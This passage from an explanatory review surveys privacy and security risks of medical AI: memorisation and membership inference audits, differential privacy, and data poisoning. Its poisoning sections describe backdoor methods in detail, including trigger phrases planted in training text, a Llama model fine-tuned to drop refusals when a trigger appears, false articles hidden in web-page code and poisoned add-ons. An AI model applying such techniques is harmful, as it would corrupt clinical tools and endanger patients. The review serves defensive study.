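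Jayaraman and Evans (2022), in *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?*, asked whether an attacker needs the model to infer a hidden attribute. They tried to identify Hispanic patients in Texas hospital records with the ethnicity hidden. One attacker inferred the ethnicity from a sample of similar records, as statisticians do with missing data. Another also had the target model and could inspect its individual neurons.

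With 5,000 similar records, the attacker without the model got about 62 of their 100 most confident picks right, and the attacker with the model got about 64. With only 50 similar records, they got 24 and 50 right. The score of 24 is no better than picking at random, since 28 per cent of the patients were Hispanic. The model was therefore valuable mainly to an attacker with few similar records. An attacker who could only query the model gained less, getting 33 right with 50 records.

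Jayaraman and Evans then removed the patients the attack had exposed most, about 39 on average, and retrained the model. The attack still exposed about 23 of them, although the new model was not trained on their records, so withholding their data would not have protected these patients.

That is little comfort to a patient whose secret gets out, as Jayaraman and Evans acknowledge. But it separates two decisions a hospital has to make. When it decides whether to publish a model, it should count every harmful inference the model makes possible, including those about strangers. When it asks patients for their records, or promises that taking part is safe, it needs to know how much worse off they will be than people who refused. Researchers can measure this by running the same attack on patients in the training data and on similar patients they left out of it.

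### How a model continues a patient's history

The comparison matters most for foundation models of health records, which predict almost everything in a patient's history. Developers turn each history into a sequence of tokens, or short codes. *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models* (Stibbe, Placidi and colleagues, 2026) tests a version in which tokens stand for parts of diagnosis, drug and procedure codes. Each blood test result becomes a token showing which tenth of the population it falls in. Other tokens mark the time between events, and the software deletes the actual dates.

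The model then learns to predict each token from the ones before it, as a language model learns to predict the next word. Given the start of a history, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The user's software picks one, adds it to the history and runs the model again. To estimate a patient's risk of dying in hospital, the software can generate 20 continuations and count how many end in death. Foresight, a model trained on English health records, also works this way.

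An attacker could supply the start of someone's real history and hope that the model generates the rest. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of how a good model should behave. It should suggest tuberculosis as a possible diagnosis for a 36-year-old with a cough and weight loss, but not for a 36-year-old with high blood pressure and a sore knee merely because that patient had tuberculosis in the training data.

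### Six tests of what a prompt can draw out

Tonekaboni and colleagues designed six tests and tried them on EHRMamba2, a model trained on MIMIC-IV. MIMIC-IV is a large set of de-identified records from a Boston hospital. Approved researchers can download it, so the team knew which patients were in the training data.

They began by checking how closely the model could reproduce 3,000 training patients' histories. They gave it nothing, the patient's age, or the first 10, 20 or 50 codes, and compared the next 100 codes it generated with the real ones. Their measure gave partial credit for related codes, such as two drugs for the same disease, and penalised events at the wrong time. The generated codes matched the real ones more closely when the model was given more codes. But the closest matches were short histories full of routine blood tests, mostly with normal results, which would be of little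 use to an attacker.

In the next test, Tonekaboni and colleagues looked for diagnoses that carry a stigma: mental illness, substance abuse and infectious diseases such as HIV. They removed codes directly related to the condition from the prompt and flagged a patient if the diagnosis appeared in more than 30 per cent of the continuations. The table gives the number of patients flagged and the share who had the condition.

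| Attacker supplies | Infectious disease | Substance abuse | Mental illness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First 10 codes | 6 (35% correct) | 49 (47%) | 8 (89%) |
| First 20 codes | 8 (44%) | 41 (59%) | 11 (73%) |
| First 50 codes | 23 (41%) | 162 (58%) | 202 (72%) |

Only 5 to 7 per cent of patients had each kind of condition, so these guesses are much better than chance. Some of them clearly come from medical knowledge. One flagged patient had a very low count of CD8 cells, a kind of immune cell, and the model predicted HIV. Tonekaboni and colleagues worried more about a 48-year-old who had arrived at the emergency department with a history of falls and left soon afterwards. The model predicted alcohol abuse in 31 per cent of the continuations. But this could also be inference from medical knowledge, because heavy drinkers often fall.

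To separate memory from inference in such cases, they changed only the patient's age in the prompt. If the model had memorised one person, the prediction should change sharply when the age is wrong. In the two cases they show, hepatitis C and alcohol abuse, the predictions stayed similar at nearby ages, which suggests that the model had learned a general pattern. The test could still miss memorisation, because a model might recognise a patient from an unusual sequence of codes and ignore the age.

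Two tests did compare training patients with others or use separate patients, and neither found a clear leak. In one, Tonekaboni and colleagues trained a classifier to find sensitive diagnoses in the model's embeddings, the lists of numbers it uses internally to represent a patient's history. The classifier scored around 0.5, which is no better than chance. But the model's own continuations from 50 codes had scored between 0.72 and 0.75 for the same kinds of diagnosis. The information must have been inside the model, so the classifier probably failed to find it, which makes its score weaker evidence against a leak than it appears.

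The other was a membership inference test on 10,000 patient samples, which scored each history by the model's confidence in its least likely tokens. Training patients scored slightly higher, but the difference was not statistically significant, even when the attacker supplied 1,024 tokens of a history. This attack applies one threshold to all patients. Attacks that set a separate threshold for each record have done far better on diagnostic models.

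Finally, they examined patients who are easy to single out, including people over 85 and those with a diagnosis or procedure that occurs only once in the training data. Given only an age and a rare code, the model produced two worrying results, one involving dependence on sedatives and the other a mild manic episode. These diagnoses nearly amount to the categories under test, substance abuse and mental illness, so an attacker who had to supply them would learn little more from the model.

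Throughout the suite, Tonekaboni and colleagues judge a leak by how sensitive the revealed fact is and how much the attacker had to know to get it. A leak does little harm if someone needs 50 codes from a patient's record to learn that the patient has a low white blood cell count, but it does great harm if they need only an age and a postcode to learn that the patient has HIV.

This is a sensible way to rank risks, though the number of codes is a crude measure of what an attacker knows. Fifty codes could come from a single hospital stay for a broken hip. A relative or an insurer might easily obtain that paperwork without knowing about a psychiatric diagnosis from years later, which would be much more useful to them.

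### The Imperial College audit

The audit by Stibbe and colleagues, who work mainly at Imperial College London, relied chiefly on the comparison with held-out patients. They trained a small model, with 49.5 million parameters, on records from 228,508 patients in MIMIC-IV and held out another 28,560. They examined it early in training, at the point where it predicted new patients best, and at the end of a four-day run.

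The reconstruction test used 3,000 training patients and 3,000 held-out patients with long histories. The model received up to 400 tokens of each history and had to predict the next 100. It did better with more context for both groups. At the two later stages, with at least 320 tokens of context, it did better on training patients by 0.6 to 0.7 percentage points, less than one extra correct token out of 100. An auditor who tested only the training patients would have seen the model reconstruct more of their histories as the context grew, and might have mistaken medical knowledge for a leak.

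They then tried to extract a diagnosis of depression. They chose 300 patients with depression from each group and gave the model the shortest opening of each patient's history that distinguished it from every other history in the training data. The openings never contained the diagnosis. Because they were short, they also left out most of the clues from which a doctor might guess depression, such as a prescription for antidepressants. The model generated 20 continuations of up to 1,000 tokens for each patient.

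| Continuations that mention depression | Training patients | Held-out patients |
|---|---|---|
| With depression, early in training | 15.5% | 14.9% |
| With depression, best model | 16.4% | 16.8% |
| With depression, end of training | 16.0% | 17.4% |
| Without depression, best model | 11.0% | 12.0% |

Chance could explain all the differences between the groups, and in the best model the held-out patients fared slightly worse. The last row shows how often the model mentions depression for patients whose records do not contain it, which is the baseline for judging whether a rate of 16 per cent is a partial success for the attacker. About 12 per cent of all patients in the data have the diagnosis. By a rough calculation from these rates, one continuation that mentions depression would raise the chance that a patient has it from 12 to about 17 per cent, or to about 16 per cent for a held-out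 patient.

The test could still have missed some leaks. In about a third of the patients with depression, the diagnosis first appears after the thousandth token, so the model may have stopped before reaching it. Averaging could also hide a few memorised patients. If the model had fully memorised one of the 300 patients, so that all 20 continuations mentioned depression, the group's rate would have risen by only about 0.3 percentage points, which is within the margin of error of around two points.

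### Random markers in every record

To rule out medical inference altogether, Stibbe and colleagues trained a second model with the same design and added a canary to the end of each patient's history. Each canary was a marker, A or B, chosen at random. They gave the model the complete history and compared the probabilities it assigned to the two markers.

| Recovery of the marker (0.5 is chance) | Training patients | Held-out patients |
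|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 0.512 | 0.503 |
| Best model | 0.549 | 0.500 |
| End of training | 0.548 | 0.498 |
| Model overfitted to 1,000 patients | 1.000 | 0.500 |

The rise from 0.512 to 0.549 is small but, with so many patients, far outside the margin of error. The model had retained something about individuals that it could not have inferred from medical knowledge. The held-out patients also had random markers, which the model had never seen, and its scores for them stayed at chance. This rules out a fault in the test that helped the model guess, such as a preference for one marker in certain kinds of patient.

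The overfitted model addresses a separate concern, that the test might be too weak to detect memorisation at all. Stibbe and colleagues trained it on only 1,000 patients for long enough to memorise them, and the test recovered their markers almost perfectly. This shows that the test detects extreme memorisation, but not how it responds to less extreme cases, such as a model that has memorised one patient in a thousand.

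For that, the scores of individual patients are more useful. Stibbe and colleagues defined a patient's score as

μ = 2π − 1

where π is the probability that the model gives to the patient's true marker when it must choose between A and B. A score of 0 means no preference, 1 means certainty about the right marker, and −1 means certainty about the wrong one. Without any memorisation, high and low scores should be equally common. In the best model, 30,529 training patients scored above 0.1 and 22,311 scored below −0.1. The excess of about 8,200 patients is 3.6 per cent of the total. But only one patient out of 228,508 scored above 0.5, and one other scored below −0.5. In the overfitted model, 979 of the 1,000 patients scored above 0.5.

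So the memory was faint and spread across many people. That is a fairly strong result in the model's favour because, judging by the batch size, it had gone through the patients' histories several hundred times by then. The model's small size probably helped to protect the patients. The training data contained about 290 million tokens, or nearly six for each parameter, which left little room to store individual histories.

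Strictly speaking, the result applies to the model with the markers, not to the original, though the two were very similar. Their average scores over five tasks, such as predicting death or readmission, were 0.817 and 0.815. A hospital could audit its own model in the same way, but it would have to pay for a second training run. Stibbe and colleagues want future audits to work on existing models without one.

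### Models trained on clinical text

Language models trained on doctors' notes and other medical text appear to retain much more. In *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, published in *Nature Communications* in June 2026, Li, Qian and colleagues (2025) gave models the opening of a text from their training data. They counted how often the output contained 30 consecutive tokens identical to the original.

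Me-LLaMA, a medical model built from the general-purpose Llama 2, did so in 15.3 per cent of cases for notes from MIMIC-III, the predecessor of MIMIC-IV. Llama 2 itself did so in 0.1 per cent. For a collection of clinical guidelines, the smaller version of Meditron, another medical model, scored 10.5 per cent and the larger version 21.8 per cent.

The comparison with Llama 2 is a less thorough check than the comparison with held-out patients. It rules out that any competent language model could have completed the text, but not that Me-LLaMA had learned one hospital's standard phrases and would have completed a new patient's notes from that hospital equally well. Standard phrases can account for much of the text a model reproduces. When Li and colleagues read 400 passages that Meditron had reproduced from the guidelines, 192 were the same disclaimer from a medical website. They call this kind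 of memorisation uninformative and count the recall of drug instructions or treatment advice as beneficial.

Their most worrying evidence comes from models they fine-tuned to diagnose disease, using the records of 10,000 real inpatients of the Yale New Haven Health System. The models became better at diagnosis, but they also regenerated 3,192 items of protected health information, the term in US law for health data linked to identifying details such as names, dates and record numbers. One patient may account for several of these items. The researchers also read 200 outputs by hand and found that 98 contained potentially sensitive information that the standard definitions of protected information do not cover, such as family relationships and highly sensitive diagnoses. Software that removes names and numbers from a model's output would not remove these details.

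A hospital cannot expect later training to erase memorised material. Li and colleagues found that up to 87 per cent of what models had memorised during their initial medical training remained after fine-tuning for a new task. Changing the randomness of the output also made little difference.

Removing repeated passages from the training data is a common precaution, since models memorise repeated text more readily. It may work poorly on clinical notes, because doctors often copy yesterday's note into today's and change a few words. For a patient with a long stay, the data may contain dozens of slightly different versions of the same note. *The mosaic memory of large language models* (Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye, 2026) found that the usual software for removing duplicates leaves such near-copies in place, and that a passage with small changes can contribute up to 0.8 times as much to memorisation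 as an exact copy.

### Why some patients can still be identifiable

The Imperial College study and the Munich study by Knolle and colleagues tested different models and gave their attackers different tasks, so their results do not necessarily conflict. The Imperial College model showed only faint signs of memorization, while attacks on some patients in the Munich study were nearly perfect.

| Study | Type of model | What the attacker supplies | What counts as success | Result |
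|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knolle and colleagues | Diagnostic | The patient's record, and similar data to train reference models | Telling that the patient was in the training data | Near-perfect for some patients |
| Tonekaboni and colleagues | Patient histories as codes | Age, or the first 10 to 50 codes | A sensitive diagnosis in over 30% of continuations | Nothing from age alone; some correct guesses from codes |
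| Stibbe and colleagues | Patient histories as codes | A short opening unique to the patient | More mentions of depression than for held-out patients | No excess |
| Li and colleagues | Medical language models | The opening of a text | 30 identical tokens in a row | 10–20% for some collections |

Recognising a record is much easier than reproducing it. The attacker in the Munich study already has the patient's scan and only needs to detect a small shift in the model's confidence. To extract a diagnosis, an attacker needs the model to output a fact they don't have, often enough to stand out from its ordinary guesses. A model may therefore have memorised enough for an attacker to recognise a record, but not enough for them to extract a diagnosis.

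Reference models also help an attacker detect small traces of memorisation. Suppose models trained with marker A on a certain patient give A a probability of 55 per cent, models trained with marker B give it 45 per cent, and each figure varies by only one percentage point from model to model. An attacker who had trained enough reference models to learn this could identify the patient's marker almost every time. In the Imperial College audit, the same patient would score only 0.1 and would look barely memorised. Some patients may therefore have been identifiable even though almost no scores were above 0.5.

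The size of the model and of the training set probably matter too. Like the Munich team, Li and colleagues found more memorisation in larger models. Li and colleagues' language models had between 7 and 70 billion parameters, at least 140 times as many as the Imperial College model. *Unconditional latent diffusion models memorize patient imaging data* (2025) reports that, in models that generate artificial medical scans, smaller models and larger datasets reduced memorisation, while training for too long increased it. The Imperial College results may therefore not hold for larger models of patient histories.

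The obvious next step would be to run the Munich attack on a model of patient histories, one patient at a time. Neither Tonekaboni and colleagues nor Stibbe and colleagues did so, and the computing time required may be one reason. Training 256 reference models at four days each would take nearly three years on the equipment that the Imperial College team used to train one, and an attacker without more computing power would need just as long.

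## Corrupting a medical model through its training data

An attacker who poisons the training data can corrupt a medical model without breaking into the finished system. Unlike the attacks on privacy, data poisoning can harm patients whose records were never in that data, because their doctors rely on the corrupted model.

### How an attacker gets in

Developers of large language models copy much of their training text from the public web, where anyone can publish. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5 per cent of Wikipedia's text. That would poison about 0.27 per cent of Dolma, a widely used collection of training text.

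Many employees can write to a hospital's records, though outsiders normally can't. *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* (Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues, 2026) identifies radiology technicians, pathology staff, data analysts and research coordinators, who handle data as part of their jobs. If fifty hospitals pool their data, an insider at any one can affect the model they all use. If the hospitals exchange model updates instead of records, a dishonest partner can tamper with the updates.

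Developers also pay people to label scans and rate a model's answers, often through outside contractors like Mercor. A rater who always prefers answers that recommend one company's drug could teach the model to recommend that drug. Souly and colleagues think attackers could infiltrate such contractors, but note that researchers have studied this less than poisoning through the public web.

A hospital can also download a base model that has already been corrupted. *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* reports that changing 1.1 per cent of a language model's parameters was enough to plant false biomedical facts, while the model performed as well as before on other biomedical tasks. *BAPLe++* (2026) examines an attack in which the attacker leaves the base model intact and hides the fault in a small add-on that adapts a medical foundation model to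 one task. A hospital might find this add-on in a public repository, or send clean data to a supplier and get a poisoned add-on back.

### What the damage looks like

The crudest kind of poisoning makes a model worse at everything. *Trustworthy AI for medical decisions* (February 2026) describes an attack on a model that predicts Parkinson's disease. After the researchers added biased records and noise to the training data, accuracy fell from 81.5 to 71.1 per cent in an assessment by race, and by 7 and 9 percentage points in assessments by age and gender. Some models resist this better than others. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) reports that mislabelling 20 per cent of a set of handwritten digits reduced one simple model's accuracy by 7 points and another's by less than 1. An attacker needs a lot of bad data to do this, and a hospital that tests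 accuracy before using the model should notice the drop.

A targeted error affects only one group of patients, one disease or one drug, and is much harder to notice. *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026) gives an example from outside medicine, a model that classifies vehicles by sound. Relabelling 48 trucks as cars, which changed 0.5 per cent of the training labels, made the model mistake 95.7 per cent of trucks for cars, while its overall accuracy stayed at 87.6 per cent. Only about 3 per cent of the examples were trucks, so the attacker relabelled roughly a sixth of them. The attack was therefore less efficient than the 0.5 per cent figure suggests.

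The rarity of trucks also explains why overall accuracy barely moved. If a class makes up a share β of the examples, a model that gets every one of them wrong loses at most β in accuracy. For a cancer that appears in one scan out of 200, β is 0.5 per cent, so a model that missed every case could still score 94.5 per cent, compared with 95 per cent for a model that found them all.

An attacker can also plant a hidden trigger, or backdoor, such as a particular phrase or visual pattern. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which researchers fine-tuned four models on hospital notes from MIMIC-III to predict whether a patient would die in hospital. The researchers found that the models were highly vulnerable to triggers.

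A backdoor usually works only if someone later puts its hidden trigger into a patient's notes or scan, which limits who can use it. But Abtahi and colleagues warn that an attacker could choose a trigger that occurs naturally, such as a turn of phrase or a sign of the patient's ethnicity. The backdoor would then work without anyone adding the trigger, and its effects would look like a targeted error.

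### False medical text in a public dataset

In January 2025, Alber and colleagues at New York University published a test of medical data poisoning in *Nature Medicine*. They replaced some of The Pile, a popular collection of training text that includes medical literature, with false articles written by an AI. Replacing 1 million of 100 billion tokens (0.001 per cent) with vaccine misinformation increased harmful content in the model's output by 4.8 per cent. The attack took 2,000 articles, which cost 5 dollars to generate, according to Tangermann's *If Even 0.001 Percent of an AI’s Training Data Is Misinformation*.

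The effect is small and the statistical evidence for it is only moderate. Carew, a physician who summarised the study, gives a P value of 0.038, which means a difference at least this large would occur about 4 per cent of the time if the false articles had no effect. He also notes that the team used only one training dataset.

More worryingly, the poisoned models did as well as clean ones on the public benchmarks that researchers normally use to evaluate medical language models. A hospital choosing between models by their benchmark scores would have had no reason to avoid the poisoned one. Checking the sources by eye might not have helped either. According to NYU Langone, the researchers' hospital, the team made up a study claiming that surgeons could safely open a patient's skull without anaesthesia, and showed that an attacker could hide such an article in the code of a web page, where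 software that collects training text would find it but a reader would not.

Alber and colleagues also developed a defence that checks the model's answers, so it doesn't depend on finding the poisoned training data. It uses a knowledge graph, a database of relationships such as which drugs treat which diseases. Software compares the medical claims in an answer with the graph and flags those that don't match it. In a simulation, the check caught 91.9 per cent of the harmful content from poisoned models.

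The check would still miss about one harmful answer in twelve. The 91.9 per cent figure also doesn't measure how many correct answers the check would flag, and doctors tend to ignore alarms that are usually false. The graph needs regular updates, or the check will flag new treatments as errors. The check can't help with a model that returns only a risk score, because nobody can look up whether a patient has a 12 per cent chance of sepsis.

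### What 250 documents can do

In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that larger training datasets are not safer from at least one kind of poisoning attack. Until recently, researchers mostly measured poison as a percentage of the training data, which implied that larger datasets were safer because an attacker would have to plant more text to reach the same percentage.

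Souly and colleagues trained language models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, on data containing 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then random gibberish. The team trained 72 models in total, including repeats and variations in the amount of clean text. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training data, about a sixth of the share that Alber and colleagues used.

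The trigger made the models produce gibberish. In a hospital, that could make a system unusable, but it would be unlikely to mislead a doctor, who would notice it at once. The experiment involved no medical advice, so it doesn't show that 250 documents could make a model recommend a dangerous dose. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour. The team also did not test whether the trigger would still work after the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a related experiment, where the trigger made a model switch from English to German, further training on clean text gradually weakened the effect.

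Teaching a model a false medical claim would probably take more than 250 documents if the subject is common in the training data. Thousands of accurate documents would contradict a false claim about aspirin, for example, whereas a made-up trigger phrase appears almost nowhere else in the data, so nothing contradicts the poisoned documents.

*Poisoning the Genome*, published in June 2026, found something similar in models trained on DNA sequences. Poisoning less than 1 per cent of the sequences caused targeted errors in both models tested. But one trigger never worked in one of the models, because it ended in one of the most common fragments in the data, and the poisoned examples couldn't override what the model had learned from the ordinary ones. If language models behave the same way, the easiest medical targets would be new drugs and rare diseases, because little accurate text exists about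 them.

In their other main experiment, Souly and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. This experiment is more relevant to hospitals, which rarely train a language model from scratch but do fine-tune existing ones. The attack's success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, and increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. Without the trigger, the model behaved normally. A hospital therefore shouldn't count on a large set of good records to dilute a few hundred bad ones.

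Anthropic argues that poisoning somewhat favours defenders, because the attacker has to choose the poisoned text before the defender inspects the data and the trained model. It adds that attackers' main difficulty is getting their text into the dataset. That is less reassuring for a hospital than for the public web, because a hospital insider's job may include adding to the records.

### From laboratory results to hospital scenarios

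Abtahi and colleagues reviewed 41 security studies to work out what these attacks would mean for health care. They concluded that 100 to 500 poisoned samples can compromise a medical AI system, usually with a success rate of at least 60 per cent. Most of the figures come from laboratory tests on general collections of images and text, which included only some medical images. The lower end of the range is also doubtful for language models trained from scratch, because 100 poisoned documents were not enough in the experiments by Souly and colleagues.

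The rest of Abtahi and colleagues' work analyzes eight hypothetical attacks. They state that none is a documented incident. In one, someone with access to a hospital's image archive adds about 250 altered images to a training set of a million. The model then misses pneumonia in certain groups of patients, and staff attribute this to familiar inequalities in health care. Abtahi and colleagues estimate that this attack would take 6 to 12 months to discover. They estimate 3 to 5 years for a poisoned system that allocates organ transplants, because there are few patients and the outcomes take years to appear.

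These are expert guesses, since there was no real attack to time. Abtahi and colleagues rated their confidence in each scenario, giving five "medium", three "low" and none "high". They reserved "high" for scenarios with direct support from studies relevant to health care. They conclude that clinical poisoning will occur and that only its timing is uncertain, which is hard to reconcile with those ratings.

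They make a stronger case about how far the damage could spread. They estimate that a supplier's poisoned base model could reach between 50 and 200 institutions at once, whereas a model poisoned at one hospital harms that hospital's patients. Each hospital using the supplier's model might see only a handful of odd results and blame its own data, unless it could learn what the others had found through a system like FLARE-AI.

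### Why confidentiality makes poisoning harder to find

Researchers anywhere can search a public dataset for false articles about vaccines, but only a few people are allowed to open a hospital's training set, and they may not know how to look for poisoned data. A hospital that buys a model is usually in a worse position, because the supplier keeps the training data secret and, as Abtahi and colleagues point out, the contract may prevent the hospital from examining the model in detail.

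Poisoning is also harder to detect when a disease is rare, because a hospital has few confirmed cases to test a model with. Suppose a sound model detects a rare cancer 80 per cent of the time and a poisoned one detects it 50 per cent of the time. A hospital tests each model on ten confirmed cases and investigates any model that finds six or fewer. It would investigate the sound model about 12 per cent of the time and pass the poisoned one about 17 per cent of the time. If it had 100 cases and investigated any model that found 65 or fewer, each error would happen about once in a thousand tests or less. A hospital could get 100 cases by combining its records with those of other hospitals, but its duty of confidentiality makes that difficult.

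Even when a hospital suspects poisoning, it may struggle to trace the bad records. An investigator would want to check who entered each one, compare it with the patient's original chart and look for similar entries elsewhere. De-identification often removes the details needed to do this. HIPAA, the US health privacy law, and the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, both allow some use of patient data for security. But Abtahi and colleagues report that most institutions avoid searching identifiable records on a large scale, for fear of breaking the rules. They describe these obstacles as practical ones that a hospital can overcome with a formal monitoring programme and a documented reason for each analysis.

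A hospital could make tracing easier by giving each training record a code and separately controlling access to the list that links codes to patients and staff. The list would need strong protection, since anyone who stole it along with the training set could undo the de-identification.

### Defences and what they miss

*Provenance records* list where each piece of training data came from, who changed it and which models used it. If a hospital learns that one clinic's data is bad, it can remove that data and retrain the affected models. Without provenance records, which Abtahi and colleagues note are often missing from hospital archives, it may have to throw away the whole dataset. But the records don't show whether an entry is true. If a technician deliberately mislabels scans during a normal shift, the records correctly show who labelled them, which is useful only once someone suspects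 the technician.

*Signed model files* protect a model on its way from the supplier to the hospital. The supplier uses a secret key to compute a signature from the file, and the hospital uses a matching public key to check it. If anyone has altered even one parameter since the supplier signed the file, the check fails. This would catch someone who downloaded a medical model, changed 1.1 per cent of its parameters and passed it off as the original. Poison already in the training data would go undetected, because the supplier would sign the poisoned model in good faith, or knowingly if the supplier were dishonest. The hospital also has to check every component, since the add-on in the *BAPLe++* attack can corrupt a system whose base model has a valid signature.

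*Screening* means looking for suspicious examples before or after training. According to *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle*, a review published in October 2026, it is impractical and too expensive for experts to read everything a large language model trains on. Software can narrow the search. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (2026) combines two established methods for medical images. Both examine the numbers a trained model uses internally to represent each image. The spectral method looks for images that stand out from others with the same label, and the clustering method looks for a small separate group among them.

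Researchers who design new attacks routinely test them against these two methods, so a capable attacker can do the same. Screening also has a drawback specific to medicine, because patients with rare diseases have unusual records too. A hospital that automatically discards unusual records will remove the patients from whom the model has most to learn. Someone with clinical knowledge should review a flagged record before anyone deletes it.

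*Held-out clinical tests* can catch a targeted error only if the hospital reports the results separately for each disease, drug and group of patients. The test cases should also come from a different source than the training data and have independently confirmed diagnoses, for example by biopsy. If a corrupt labeller worked on both sets, a model that had learned the false labels would score well by repeating them. Even a careful test will miss a hidden trigger unless one of the cases contains it.

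*Comparison with an older model* can find errors that nobody thought to test for. The hospital runs the old and new versions on the same patients and examines the cases where they disagree. Abtahi and colleagues propose adding models from other suppliers and watching for a sudden rise in disagreement about one group of patients. Some disagreement is normal, since expert radiologists disagree on about 3 to 5 per cent of cases. The comparison can continue while the models are in use, so it may catch a trigger when it first appears in a real patient's file.

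This works only if just one of the models is poisoned. Two versions built on the same corrupted base model may agree on the same mistake. A new model may also disagree with an old one because medical practice has changed and the new model is right. Abtahi and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has validated their proposal in a hospital, and that they don't know how many alerts it would generate or how much computing it would need.

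A hospital with a limited budget should probably begin with provenance records and separate test results for each group. Both are useful even if nobody attacks, because they also expose ordinary mistakes in the data.

### AI agents as security auditors

Few hospitals have staff who can test a model's security. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (Eniolade, July 2026) tested whether AI agents could do some of this work. Each agent received a trained clinical model, a patient dataset and written instructions for an audit. The instructions described the methods step by step but included no working code. The agent had to write the code, run it and produce a report within 40 turns.

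The audit measured four things:

- whether small, deliberate changes to a patient's data could fool the model
- how well the model resisted membership inference
- whether its stated probabilities matched what happened to patients
- how far a patient's data had to change before the prediction flipped

The agent then combined the results into a single score, which Eniolade compared with one calculated in advance. The task had six versions, three using breast cancer data and three using data on deaths in intensive care from MIMIC-IV. Three AI models attempted each version three times, making 54 runs.

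| Model | Successful audits | Cost of 18 runs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 18 of 18 | $8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18 of 18 | $12 |
| GPT-4o | 11 of 18 | $27 |

When GPT-4o failed, it stopped before writing the report, submitted an empty file or made an arithmetic mistake when combining the results. A missing report is obvious, but an arithmetic mistake is more dangerous because it produces a plausible score that a hospital without a specialist might accept.

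The two successful models cost less than a dollar per audit, so a hospital could repeat these tests every time it updates a medical model. But the agents were following a detailed plan, so their success doesn't show that they could find a weakness nobody had described to them. None of the four tests checks for poisoning, so a model with a hidden trigger could get a high score. A hospital would have to add checks for poisoning to the instructions. If the agent runs on an outside company's service, the hospital would also have to keep patient records out of the agent's messages.

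## Training with a mathematical privacy limit

An audit can only rule out attacks the auditor thinks to try. Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry and two colleagues introduced in 2006, limits what any attack on a finished model can reveal about a single record, including attacks not yet invented. Developers achieve this by adding random noise during training, which also makes the model learn less. The loss was large in VaultGemma, a language model Google released in September 2025. In experiments on medical images, it ranged from almost nothing to a complete failure to learn.

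### The definition

Take two training sets, D and D′, that are identical except that one of them includes a certain patient's record. Training involves chance, so each set could produce many different models. Let S be any collection of possible models, such as all those that give the patient's X-ray more than a 97 per cent probability of pneumonia. A training method M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair of training sets and every S,

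Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Under this limit, adding or removing one record can make any result at most e^ε times as likely, plus a small allowance δ. The factor e^ε is about 1.1 when ε is 0.1, 2.7 when ε is 1, and nearly 3,000 when ε is 8.

*Differential privacy for medical deep learning* (Mohammadi, Vejdanihemmat and colleagues, 2026), a review of 74 studies, recommends a δ no larger than 1/n, where n is the number of records. δ should be much smaller than that, because a method that published one randomly chosen record in full would satisfy the definition of differential privacy with ε = 0 and δ = 1/n.

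### How developers add the noise

In ordinary training, software calculates a gradient for each batch of records. The gradient is a list of numbers used to adjust every parameter to reduce the model's error. The private version, DP-SGD (differentially private stochastic gradient descent), works as follows.

1. Draw a batch at random, giving every record the same small chance of inclusion.
2. Calculate a separate gradient gᵢ for each record i in the batch.
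3. Clip each gradient. If its length exceeds a limit C, shrink it to length C: g̃ᵢ = gᵢ · min(1, C/‖gᵢ‖).
4. Add up the clipped gradients, add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every number in the total, and divide by the batch size B: ĝ = (Σ g̃ᵢ + noise) / B.
5. Update the parameters θ, using a step size η: θ ← θ − ηĝ.
6. Add the privacy cost of this step to a running total, and stop before the total exceeds the chosen ε.

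Clipping limits each record's contribution to C. Otherwise, one very unusual record could produce a gradient so large that no fixed amount of noise would hide it. Suppose that C and σ are both 1 and a batch contains 1,000 records. If every record's gradient has length 1 and points in the same direction, the gradients add up to 1,000 while the noise is about 1, so the model learns the pattern easily. A pattern that appears in only one record contributes at most 1, which is no larger than the noise.

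The accounting in the last step matters because privacy loss accumulates over many training steps. If each of 10,000 steps has a privacy loss of ε = 0.01, adding them gives a total of 100, which is useless as a guarantee. Mohammadi and colleagues describe a more precise method in which the total grows roughly with the square root of the number of steps, giving about 1 in this example.

Once training ends, querying the model does not increase the total privacy loss, because the model's answers depend on the training records only through its finished parameters. Mohammadi and colleagues explain this in one part of their review, but elsewhere they write that repeated queries use up the privacy budget, which is true only of systems that use the records again, for example to continue training.

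### What the limit does to membership inference

The limit on membership inference follows from the definition in one step. Let S be all the models for which an attack would conclude that the patient's X-ray was in the training data. The true positive rate is then Pr[M(D) ∈ S], where D includes the X-ray, and the false positive rate is Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]. Therefore

true positive rate ≤ e^ε × false positive rate + δ

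*Hyperparameters in Score-Based Membership Inference Attacks* (2025) gives a second limit, which comes from applying the definition to the models for which the attack answers "not a member":

true positive rate ≤ 1 − e^(−ε) × (1 − δ − false positive rate)

The table uses whichever limit is lower. Its last two columns are based on a formula in *Practical Bayes-Optimal Membership Inference Attacks* (2025), under which the model can multiply the odds that someone is a member by at most e^ε. All the figures are calculated with δ set to zero.

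| ε | Most members an attack can find, at a false positive rate of 0.1% | Greatest certainty for an attacker who starts from even odds | Greatest certainty starting from 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
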